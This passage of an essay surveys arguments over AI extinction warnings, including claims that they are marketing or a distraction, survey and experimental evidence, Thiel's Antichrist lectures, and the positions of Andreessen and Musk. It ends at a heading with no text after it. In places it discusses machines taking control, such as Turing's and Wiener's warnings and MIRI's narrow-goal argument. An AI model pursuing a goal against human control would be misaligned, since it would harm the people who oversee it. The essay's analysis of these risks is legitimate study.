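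Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the opposite suspicion, that AI leaders call for a slower pace because they want to cut the enormous sums they are spending on a race nobody can win. The warnings are therefore supposed both to bring in money and to excuse spending less of it. Either motive could be true of a particular company at a particular time, but a critic who picks whichever one fits that week's news has a theory that no evidence could count against.

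### Sincere warnings that sell

A sincere warning can also work as an advertisement. Suppose a woman who wants her neighbour's guard dog gone tells everyone on her street that it nearly killed a man. Someone shopping for a guard dog overhears her and asks where the neighbour bought it. The shopper's interest doesn't make her warning false or the dog less dangerous.

TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt but says that breathless claims of doom tend to inflate what AI companies are selling. Coxon's denial can't settle the matter, because he can vouch for his own intentions but not for how investors will react.

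Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, also separates belief from interest, though he thinks the belief is mistaken. He notes that OpenAI wants to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to show how powerful its models are. But the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he thinks a real commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour.

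Philip Ball suggests in Prospect that the marketing may have come first and the belief afterwards. He says the technology giants promoted a myth of super-smart men whose creations most people can't understand, and did it so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". If he's right, asking whether executives are sincere won't reveal much about where their opinions came from.

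In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball also concludes that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. That seems too strong. People inside a company have money and status at stake, and the company probably attracted believers to begin with, but they also see systems that outsiders haven't seen. A sensible reader would give more weight to their reports of what they have seen a model do than to their predictions about humanity's future.

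### Distraction from what?

Ball's own objection is mainly about distraction. He accepts that AI poses real risks, including low-quality generated content, the theft of intellectual property, the energy used by data centers, the hidden human toll of preparing data, and lost jobs. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who warns that if regulation is built around "a future fantasy", people will "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us". *Big bang, low bar* also quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that had made the same complaint. It urged readers in its headline to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

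O'Connell has a personal stake in one of the present harms. He writes that he would hate the world to end before he receives a cheque for the several thousand dollars Anthropic owes him, his share of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books the company used in training.

The German organisation AlgorithmWatch makes a more moderate complaint. It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets "outsized attention" when existing models urgently need governing. One can agree with this judgement about proportion without believing that anyone has forgotten about surveillance or copyright.

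The full distraction claim, that attention to extinction *reduces* attention to present harms, is stronger. If it is true, we should expect people who read about extinction to worry less about bias or job losses, newspapers to cover these harms less, and legislatures to neglect them.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose a convenient question afterwards. They ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

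Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep differences in style from affecting the results, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

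The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows those ratings.

| How people rated immediate harms after reading about extinction | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
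|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 (first) | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 (second), just short of significant after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 (second), not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if all were false, one would expect three or four to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance.

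In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would be less serious, which does look like distraction. But the drop narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the third experiment, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. Judging by a calculation from the third experiment's published figures, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. So these headlines probably distracted people only slightly, if at all.

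Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them. Even people who had just read five stories about the end of humanity worried more about bias, misinformation and jobs than about extinction.

### What a survey leaves out

These experiments measured opinions moments after people had read a few headlines, so they cannot show what months of such headlines would do. A more serious problem is that a survey removes the scarcity that causes distraction. Participants thought about immediate harms because the researchers asked about them, whereas an editor with one front page, or a legislative committee with time for two hearings, has to leave something out. Hoes was more careful than her article's title when she said in the University of Zurich's announcement that the discussion of long-term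 risks is "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present ones.

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to support its claim that one worry about AI tends to add to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. That work comes closest to an opposite finding, but it concerns institutions rather than individuals, so both could be right.

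The evidence about newspapers is mixed. *Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three leading American dailies, found that their coverage was mostly cautious and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Hoes and Gilardi, however, cite a study of British headlines in which alarming coverage was often about existential risk. Both analyses predate the September 2026 wave of warnings, when coverage may well have been different for a few weeks.

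Even that wave gave the critics an audience. Ball, O'Connell and Current Affairs used the news about extinction to write about data centers, copyright, wages and corporate power. Without Coxon, fewer people might have read about these subjects that month.

The distraction theory also assumes that the warnings of 2023 captured enough public attention to crowd out other issues, but it is unclear whether they did. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rises more when the danger is closer to people's own lives, such as losing a job. According to the paper, there is little strong evidence that even the widely publicized *Statement on AI Risk* made the public more interested in regulating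 AI.

If the warnings are advertisements, they have not persuaded most Americans that AI will be good for society. In a Pew Research poll that Salon reports, 16 per cent expected it to be good and 40 per cent expected it to be bad, while the rest thought it would be equally good and bad or weren't sure.

On lawmaking, Swoboda and colleagues point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also mention President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They admit that some trade-offs are real, since money spent on removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. The two examples show that politicians could deal with present harms while extinction warnings were in the news, but they can't show what lawmakers would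 have done without the warnings.

O'Connell's article suggests a simpler reason why present harms go unregulated. He recalls that Silicon Valley has lobbied hard against government rules, and says that technology billionaires came to support Donald Trump partly because he promised to repeal Biden's rules. Those rules dealt with present harms as well as future ones. Companies that lobby against both kinds of rule don't need to distract the public. It is a separate question whether they have also used the warnings to obtain rules that suit them, which is called regulatory capture.

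### The paper-clip machine as a picture of capitalism

O'Connell does find "some poetic truth" in the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. He has always read the runaway machine as a metaphor for capitalism. A company set on dominating its market uses up human lives as raw material for profit, much as Bostrom's machine uses up everything to make paper clips. On this reading, the story draws attention to the present power of technology companies rather than distracting from it.

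In using this metaphor, O'Connell also accepts a large part of MIRI's argument, which is that a system can do enormous damage in pursuit of a narrow goal without any malice. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that a corporation is the mild case, because it needs workers and customers, and a court can break it up. A superintelligence that could run its own factories would not need anyone. O'Connell rejects this last step, but his metaphor gives no reason to do so.

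## How the tech right itself sees extinction warnings

Two of the best-known leaders of Silicon Valley's right wing attack extinction warnings, though they ought to welcome them if the warnings suited their politics. In the autumn of 2025 Peter Thiel told a private audience in San Francisco that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Marc Andreessen had already listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress. Elon Musk is the exception, because he belongs to the tech right but has warned about AI for longer than most of the people the tech right criticizes.

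### Antichrist or Armageddon

In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a tyrant and false saviour who appears shortly before the end of the world. Thiel, a Protestant, thinks the name can also apply to a system, such as communism. His interest in the subject owes much to René Girard, a literary scholar at Stanford who read the Bible's prophecies as a forecast of what people would do to each other once their weapons were powerful enough.

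In the first half of a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Thiel discusses nuclear war, engineered viruses, AI-guided weapons and environmental damage, and says there is "some truth to all of them". He complains that people who worry about one of these risks usually ignore the others. He adds another he considers just as large, a totalitarian world government, which he thinks nobody could ever reverse.

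Thiel explains how such a government might arise in the Hoover Institution's *Part II*. Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, writing around 1900, each imagined an Antichrist who takes over the world, but neither gave a convincing reason why everyone submits to him. In Thiel's summary, the Antichrist makes hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember afterwards. Thiel calls this a plot hole and thinks the events of 1945 provided the missing reason. After Hiroshima, people were afraid of weapons that could destroy everything, and somebody could use that fear to gain power.

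Thiel's argument about extinction warnings follows from this. If someone persuades the public that a technology could end the world, the remedy has to be worldwide, because other countries would carry on if only one stopped. For AI, Thiel says, a world authority would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Nobody would want that for its own sake, but people might accept it if they thought the alternative was Armageddon. He therefore expects the Antichrist to talk about Armageddon constantly and to promise "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Such a person would probably look like a great humanitarian or, he says, "an effective altruist".

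Thiel acknowledges a secular version of this, the choice of "one world or none" presented in a short 1946 American film about the atomic bomb. He thinks "Antichrist or Armageddon?" puts the same question better, because both answers are plainly bad and people will look for a third. His own third answer is to keep nation states, bargain hard over trade and go on developing dangerous technologies. He thinks a society without growth would be worse, since people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and politics would become more authoritarian.

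*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that neither endorses nor attacks Thiel, restates his argument for readers who aren't religious. Would-be dictators often exaggerate a threat to gain power, so if the danger from AI is small and regulation would be costly, people who demand it deserve suspicion. The first condition matters most, and Thiel believes it. The post quotes him as saying that AI is "roughly on the scale of the internet in the late '90s" and may not even be enough to end economic stagnation.

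Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 5 per cent but create a 1 per cent chance of permanent world tyranny. The treaty would be worth accepting for anyone who thinks the tyranny would be less than five times as bad as extinction. If the chance of extinction were only 0.1 per cent to begin with, the same treaty would not be worth accepting for anyone who thinks the tyranny would be even a fifth as bad as extinction. Thiel and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about how terrible a world dictatorship would be and still disagree about the treaty if they estimated the chance of extinction differently.

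Thiel says he worries more about world government because hardly anybody else does. This neglect is a good reason for somebody to study the subject, but it is not evidence that a world government is likely. Effective altruists also favour neglected problems, but they are supposed to consider how large a problem is too.

Thiel is also very quick to conclude that an AI treaty would lead to a world state. Most countries have signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and accept inspectors, and no world government has followed. Yudkowsky and Soares want a similar arrangement for AI. Thiel could answer that computer chips are much more common than enriched uranium, so an AI treaty would need more intrusive policing. That objection becomes serious if powerful AI can eventually run on ordinary computers. As long as the most advanced systems need enormous data centers, inspectors could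 monitor those instead of everyone's keystrokes.

Thiel's use of the Bible also has problems. Michaelson, in *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, points out that in Paul's letter "peace and safety" is what complacent people say just before destruction surprises them, while the faithful expect the end and stay awake. It is not the Antichrist's slogan. *EA as Antichrist* agrees that this is the usual reading. On that reading, the verse fits someone who says AI is nothing to worry about better than it fits Yudkowsky.

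### The katechon and Carl Schmitt

Thiel also borrows from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, which mentions a restrainer (*katechon* in Greek) that holds back the "lawless one" until the proper time. Paul never explains what the restrainer is, as a theologian writing for USC Dornsife notes, so later readers have been free to interpret it for themselves. Many early Christians thought it was the Roman Empire.

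Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, turned the katechon into a political idea. He feared the unification of the world under one power and thought a state that prevented it would be doing God's work, even if the state was wicked. According to Michaelson, Schmitt cast Hitler in this role. Farrow recounts in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. Palaver was highly critical of them, but Michaelson thinks Thiel has embraced them.

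Thiel's candidate for the katechon, the force that restrains the Antichrist, is the United States. He credits its Cold War anti-communism, among other things, with holding back a world state. But he also thinks any power strong enough to restrain the Antichrist is strong enough to become him. In remarks quoted by The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, he calls America "ground zero of the one-world state, ground zero of the resistance". Some accounts describe the katechon differently. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* identifies it as the bureaucracy and regulation that hold back technology, which would make it something to overcome. Thiel's quoted words about America don't support that reading.

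Thiel's objection to extinction warnings also applies to his own use of the katechon. He warns that fear of an ultimate catastrophe will persuade people to accept extraordinary power, but fear of the Antichrist can justify the same power for whoever claims to be holding him back. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that Thiel praised the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s as a "rogue thing" and spoke fondly of an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse." Such reasoning can lead to support for dictatorship, as Schmitt's career as a Nazi jurist shows.

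Palantir sells data analysis and surveillance tools to governments, including the one that Thiel thinks the Antichrist might capture. The UnPopulist asks why he has spent decades equipping it. He gives a partial answer in transcripts that The Nerd Reich, a hostile newsletter, published in *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'* He says that he started companies like PayPal and Palantir as alternatives to the system, and admits that they "get partially co-opted". That doesn't explain why he would go on supplying the tools.

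### San Francisco, Rome and Nashville

Thiel gave the first major lecture on the Antichrist in Paris in 2023, according to *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*. The lectures became national news in 2025. That September and October, he spoke on four evenings at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, for a group that promotes Christianity in the technology industry. Tickets cost $200. The talks were off the record, but several newspapers obtained recordings.

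On the first evening Thiel said that the Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been an evil scientist, but that today's is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the second lecture he added Bostrom and called all three "legionnaires". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that legionnaires are unwitting foot soldiers of evil, because the treaties and agencies they call for would give a future tyrant what he needs.

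AI was only part of Thiel's subject, and he also raised financial grievances that don't depend on it. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) quotes him complaining about an "incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" and saying that it has become "quite difficult to hide one's money".

Some of Thiel's tests for the Antichrist are broad enough to include his allies. He said that people who want to be the Antichrist crave a Nobel Peace Prize, at a time when Donald Trump was openly campaigning for one. He also offered to listen to anyone who sincerely argued that Trump was the Antichrist. A spokesman later said that Thiel doesn't believe Trump is the Antichrist and was challenging liberals to make a case he knew they couldn't make.

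In a dry reply to the *Washington Post*, quoted by The Nerd Reich, Yudkowsky said he understood that authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's views "compatible with conventional Christian belief". The reply doesn't address Thiel's political argument. An article Yudkowsky wrote for *The Atlantic* comes closer to answering it. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* quotes a passage in which he asks for an international treaty to stop "the race for superintelligence" and rein in all the companies at once. Thiel is right that Yudkowsky wants worldwide enforcement, but wrong that he wants to stop all science, since the treaty would leave nearly all of it alone.

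Thiel then took the argument to the Catholic Church. He and Sam Wolfe published "Voyages to the End of the World" in the religious magazine *First Things* in November 2025, and in March 2026 he repeated the lectures a short walk from the Vatican. Bove (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous". The Catholic universities first linked to the event denied any official part in it, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, asked in the title of an essay whether Thiel should burn at the stake.

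In July, Thiel and Wolfe published a second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist". They portray the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify his authority, and who absorbs Christianity instead of persecuting it. Thiel writes that he became interested in the subject partly because nobody else discusses it, a remark reproduced in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026). It is hard to believe that nobody else in America discusses it. David Gibson, who directs a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University, calls Thiel's outlook "a fairly standard-issue American evangelical worldview". Relevant, a Christian magazine, summarises Gibson's analysis, including his point that end-times belief runs from the religious revivals of the eighteenth century to the bestselling *Left Behind* novels.

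Pope Leo XIV has made AI one of his main subjects and called for restraint in its use, and Thiel's attacks on him have become steadily harsher. *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI*, published by the pro-pope newsletter Letters from Leo, collects these attacks. At Aspen in July, Thiel said Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", and in Berlin in September he called the pope "a useful idiot" for them. A few days later he began another lecture series in Nashville, where he said the pope had needed a popular cause "to distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals" and had found one in AI. He accused Barack Obama of using AI's unpopularity in a similar way. The newsletter's *The Global Capital of Protestantism* reported that at the last lecture, on 19 October, he told Nashville to "fight".

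The newsletter answers that Leo named AI as a priority two days after his election in May 2025, and that he signed his letter to the Church about AI on a symbolic anniversary. These dates show that his interest wasn't sudden, but they can't disprove the accusation, because the abuse scandals are much older than his papacy. The published extracts contain no evidence for the accusation either. Thiel is making the same distraction argument about the pope that critics on the left make about AI companies. Like them, he needs to show that attention to AI has reduced attention to something else.

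Thiel has allies in this, including Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with him and defends the lectures in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. But most investors who dislike AI regulation don't use religious arguments against it. Digi24's *Peter Thiel îi atacă dur pe Obama și pe Papa Leon*, which relays *Politico*'s report on the Nashville recordings, notes that his religious language and his attacks on the pope go further than anything from his politically active peers.

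Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of Thiel's argument but doesn't refute it, just as owning shares in an AI company doesn't refute an executive's warning. Lichtenberg's better point is that this language prevents debate. If the people who propose a rule for AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss with them whether it is a good rule. In a *Guardian* article that The Week's *Religion* summarises, the historian Matthew Avery Sutton similarly says that once people regard their opponents as Satan's agents, compromise becomes "complicity".

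### Andreessen's secular version

Marc Andreessen, whose venture-capital firm invests heavily in AI, also thinks that stopping technology is the great danger, but he doesn't invoke the Antichrist. In October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long series of short declarations, many beginning "We believe". He calls for "accelerationism" and predicts a population of 50 billion or more that will eventually settle other planets. The enemies he lists are ideas, not people, and include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it is used.

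Marc Andreessen argues that AI could prevent a great many deaths, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down costs lives. He calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

The argument is sound but incomplete. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented, equal to 0.075 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only those 8 billion, a year's delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends on believing that the risk is close to zero, or that delay would do nothing to reduce it.

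Marc Andreessen believes the risk of human extinction from AI is close to zero. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. MIRI would reply that its argument doesn't require a machine to come alive, just as the chess program Stockfish doesn't have to be alive to win.

The same essay contains two of the accusations that the left makes. Andreessen described the AI risk movement as an apocalyptic cult and divided its members into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The names come from the American ban on alcohol, which sincere Christians supported on moral grounds and criminals supported because they could sell illegal drink. His Baptists truly fear AI, while his bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. David Sacks, whom Trump chose to advise him on AI, has argued something similar.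 Someone who wants almost no regulation can use these arguments about religion and self-interest just as well as critics who want much more, so neither argument can settle who is right about policy.

### Elon Musk

Musk doesn't fit any simple account of the tech right. In 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". The next year he helped found OpenAI, which its founders presented as a safer alternative to leaving AI to Google. In 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that his years of trying to persuade people to slow down and regulate AI had been futile.

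In March 2023 Elon Musk signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their largest systems. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month. In July 2024 he endorsed Trump, days after the Republicans had adopted a platform promising to repeal President Biden's order on AI. In August he said California should probably pass its bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The bill would have applied to xAI, and most of the industry opposed it. He then spent more than $250 million on the election and served in Trump's administration.

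On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Musk, one of the most powerful men on the tech right, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. He was publicly endorsing the kind of worldwide coordination that Thiel fears.

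Commercial self-interest could explain both the letter of 2023 and the post of 2026, since a company behind its rivals gains when everyone slows down. It can't explain the demon remark, which Musk made when he had no AI company to promote, and it doesn't explain very well why he supported the Californian bill. A kinder reading is that he believes the danger is real but that somebody will build the technology anyway, so he would rather do it himself. Even if he is sincere, this reasoning could still do harm, because every founder who follows it adds another competitor to the race. The post of September 2026 required no sacrifice from him and committed xAI to nothing, so it adds little to what was already known about his opinions.

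Musk fits the critics' account because he warns of extinction, builds AI, wants to settle Mars and has worked for Trump. Their account is harder to apply to the others, who don't resemble him.

### How could the warnings serve people who oppose them?

Klein and Taylor place Thiel and Musk in the same camp of technological end-timers. But Thiel spent three years telling audiences that people who warn of extinction are preparing the way for the Antichrist, which is strange if such warnings are part of that camp's ideology. Critics could answer this objection in several ways.

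Critics can point out that Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, in 2005. The following year, as Gizmodo recounts, the two men joined Ray Kurzweil in launching the Singularity Summit at Stanford, which grew into an important meeting place for futurists and AI researchers. DeepMind's founders later used the summit to approach Thiel for money. This is strong evidence that the tech right helped spread the idea of superintelligence. But when Thiel began funding the institute, it hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself. It has since begun campaigning for a halt, and Thiel condemns that campaign. His early donations therefore don't show that the institute is serving him today.

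A second answer is that the two sides share their deepest beliefs, about superintelligence and about humanity's future in space, and disagree only over tactics. Gebru and Torres say something like this of the movements they call TESCREAL. It is true of Musk and Yudkowsky, and half true of Andreessen, who looks forward to settling other planets but not to a machine with goals of its own. It fits Thiel badly, because he rejects the belief in superintelligence but accepts part of the other side's case for caution. In the first half of the Hoover interview, he called talk of a "godlike intelligence" part of the "futuristic transhumanist nonsense". He also said that, if he had to score the Silicon Valley debate, the effective altruists were winning, because AI has many dangerous uses and nobody quite knows how it will work.

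Critics also say that doomers and accelerationists both present AI as inevitable, which discourages the public from resisting it. The table compares what the four men have said.

| | Could AI kill everyone? | Can people stop it? | Should they slow it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Takes the fear seriously, but expects an effect like the internet's | Yes, and he expects them to | No |
| Andreessen | No | Yes, at the cost of many lives | No |
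| Musk | Yes | Called his own efforts futile in 2018 | Yes, while building it himself |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, almost certainly | Yes, by treaty | Yes, stop entirely |

Only Musk comes close to saying that AI is unstoppable. *EA as Antichrist* quotes Thiel's prediction that AI is "gonna be outlawed, it's gonna be regulated", like so many other inventions. Thiel lectures against regulation because he thinks it might succeed, and Andreessen would have little reason to write a manifesto if he thought acceleration was certain. The charge of inevitability is fair against some company executives, including Amodei when he compared AI to a train that will not stop. It does not apply to campaigners who want to stop AI, or to investors who fear those campaigners will succeed.

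The critics have a more promising answer, which is that the tech right can find an enemy useful without agreeing with him on anything. When Yudkowsky says that governments should be ready to bomb a rogue data center, Thiel can present every milder rule as the first step towards world government. He already does this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, by describing it as a regulator for the whole world. Laws about data center pollution or bias in hiring software have nothing to do with Armageddon, but they are easier to oppose once the audience thinks that all AI regulation leads to world government.

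That would be a real help to the tech right, though an unintended one that is hard to measure. Thiel found other enemies in Thunberg, Obama, the pope and the tax authorities, so he probably did not need Yudkowsky as one. The warnings also seem to have divided the tech right, since Musk responded to Amodei's by agreeing with him.

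## The safety community's case

Critics on the left and investors on the tech right both tend to explain extinction warnings by who benefits from them, such as a company that wants money or a future tyrant who wants power. Members of the AI safety community answer that people worried about losing control of machines decades before there were AI companies, and that many who worry today have no AI to sell. They also point to what AI systems did in the summer of 2026. But they disagree about how much this evidence proves, and some of the sharpest reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came from writers who also fear that AI could cause human extinction.

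### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human abilities and should be expected to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control in animals and machines, warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker alongside Turing, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention humans needed to make. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Good made this last claim only on the condition that the machine remained controllable.

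None of these men was raising money for an AI company, so the worry can't have begun as an advertisement for one. This is a weaker reply to O'Connell, who objects to how the industry uses the warning now, because a company can exploit an old idea as easily as a new one. It doesn't weaken the religion scholars' case either, since their sources are far older than 1951, and Turing himself mentioned Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel whose characters destroy their machines for fear that the machines will come to rule them. All three men were also writing about machines taking control, which might or might not kill everyone. The detailed arguments that it would came later, from writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

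### What AI researchers answer

Hinton and Bengio are the usual examples of people who warn without a product to promote. But famous names and signatures can't show how common the worry is, because people who disagree don't sign. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

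Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the main question was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

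The table compares the answers with those from the previous round, which Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported in a peer-reviewed journal. AI Impacts defends that round against its critics in its *FAQ*.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who replied | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer to the main question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |
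| Gave at least a 10% chance | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | 51%, combining three versions of the question |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. In 2023, the answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent even with the most extreme tenth left out.

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in the latest round did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest. AI Impacts has good answers to this, at least for 2023. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than humans gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else.

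People who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave much the same number as their colleagues. This makes it unlikely that committed worriers produced the result, but it also means the number may not reflect much careful thought.

In the latest round, about 760 researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. They would make up only 4 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted if none of those who didn't reply shared that view. Even so, 760 published researchers are far too many to dismiss as a few executives with a financial interest. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

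The wording of a question can change the answers by decades. Researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, which sounds almost equivalent, the date moved to 2098. This is a reasonable ground for doubting the 10 per cent figure. AI Impacts itself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". It claims only, and correctly, that they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

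The main question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs, so a researcher could answer 10 per cent while thinking it very unlikely that everyone will die. Other surveys include even less severe outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

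The AI Impacts results also do not show that researchers side with the campaigners. Asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the present one. False information, such as deepfakes, was a substantial or extreme concern for 83 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited in Portfolio, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can take a 10 per cent risk seriously and still worry more about something that is already happening. More of the field therefore shares the priorities of AI ethics researchers such as Bender and Raji than the extinction figures suggest.

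AI models seem to give estimates similar to the researchers', though this adds very little evidence. Kauk put the question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, with much less variation than among people. In their explanations, 18 per cent referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written.

### A motive is a reason to check

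Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has invited people to be suspicious of her warnings because an AI laboratory pays her. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the series of video interviews, by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which she said so. Her attitude is sensible. Her pay gives people a reason to doubt her warnings, but they should still check whether the warnings are true.

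Motives alone also don't give a clear answer, because people who deny the danger have motives too. Andreessen has money at stake, as Altman does, so a reader who discounts one for that reason has to discount the other.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the same point by suggesting that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, people wouldn't spend much time saying it was probably overselling its nuclear weapons. The comparison isn't perfect, because nuclear weapons are known to work and nobody has built a superintelligence. A company that boasted of a weapon it could never build would be guilty of fraud at most, but someone would still have to inspect its work to establish that.

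### The attack on Hugging Face

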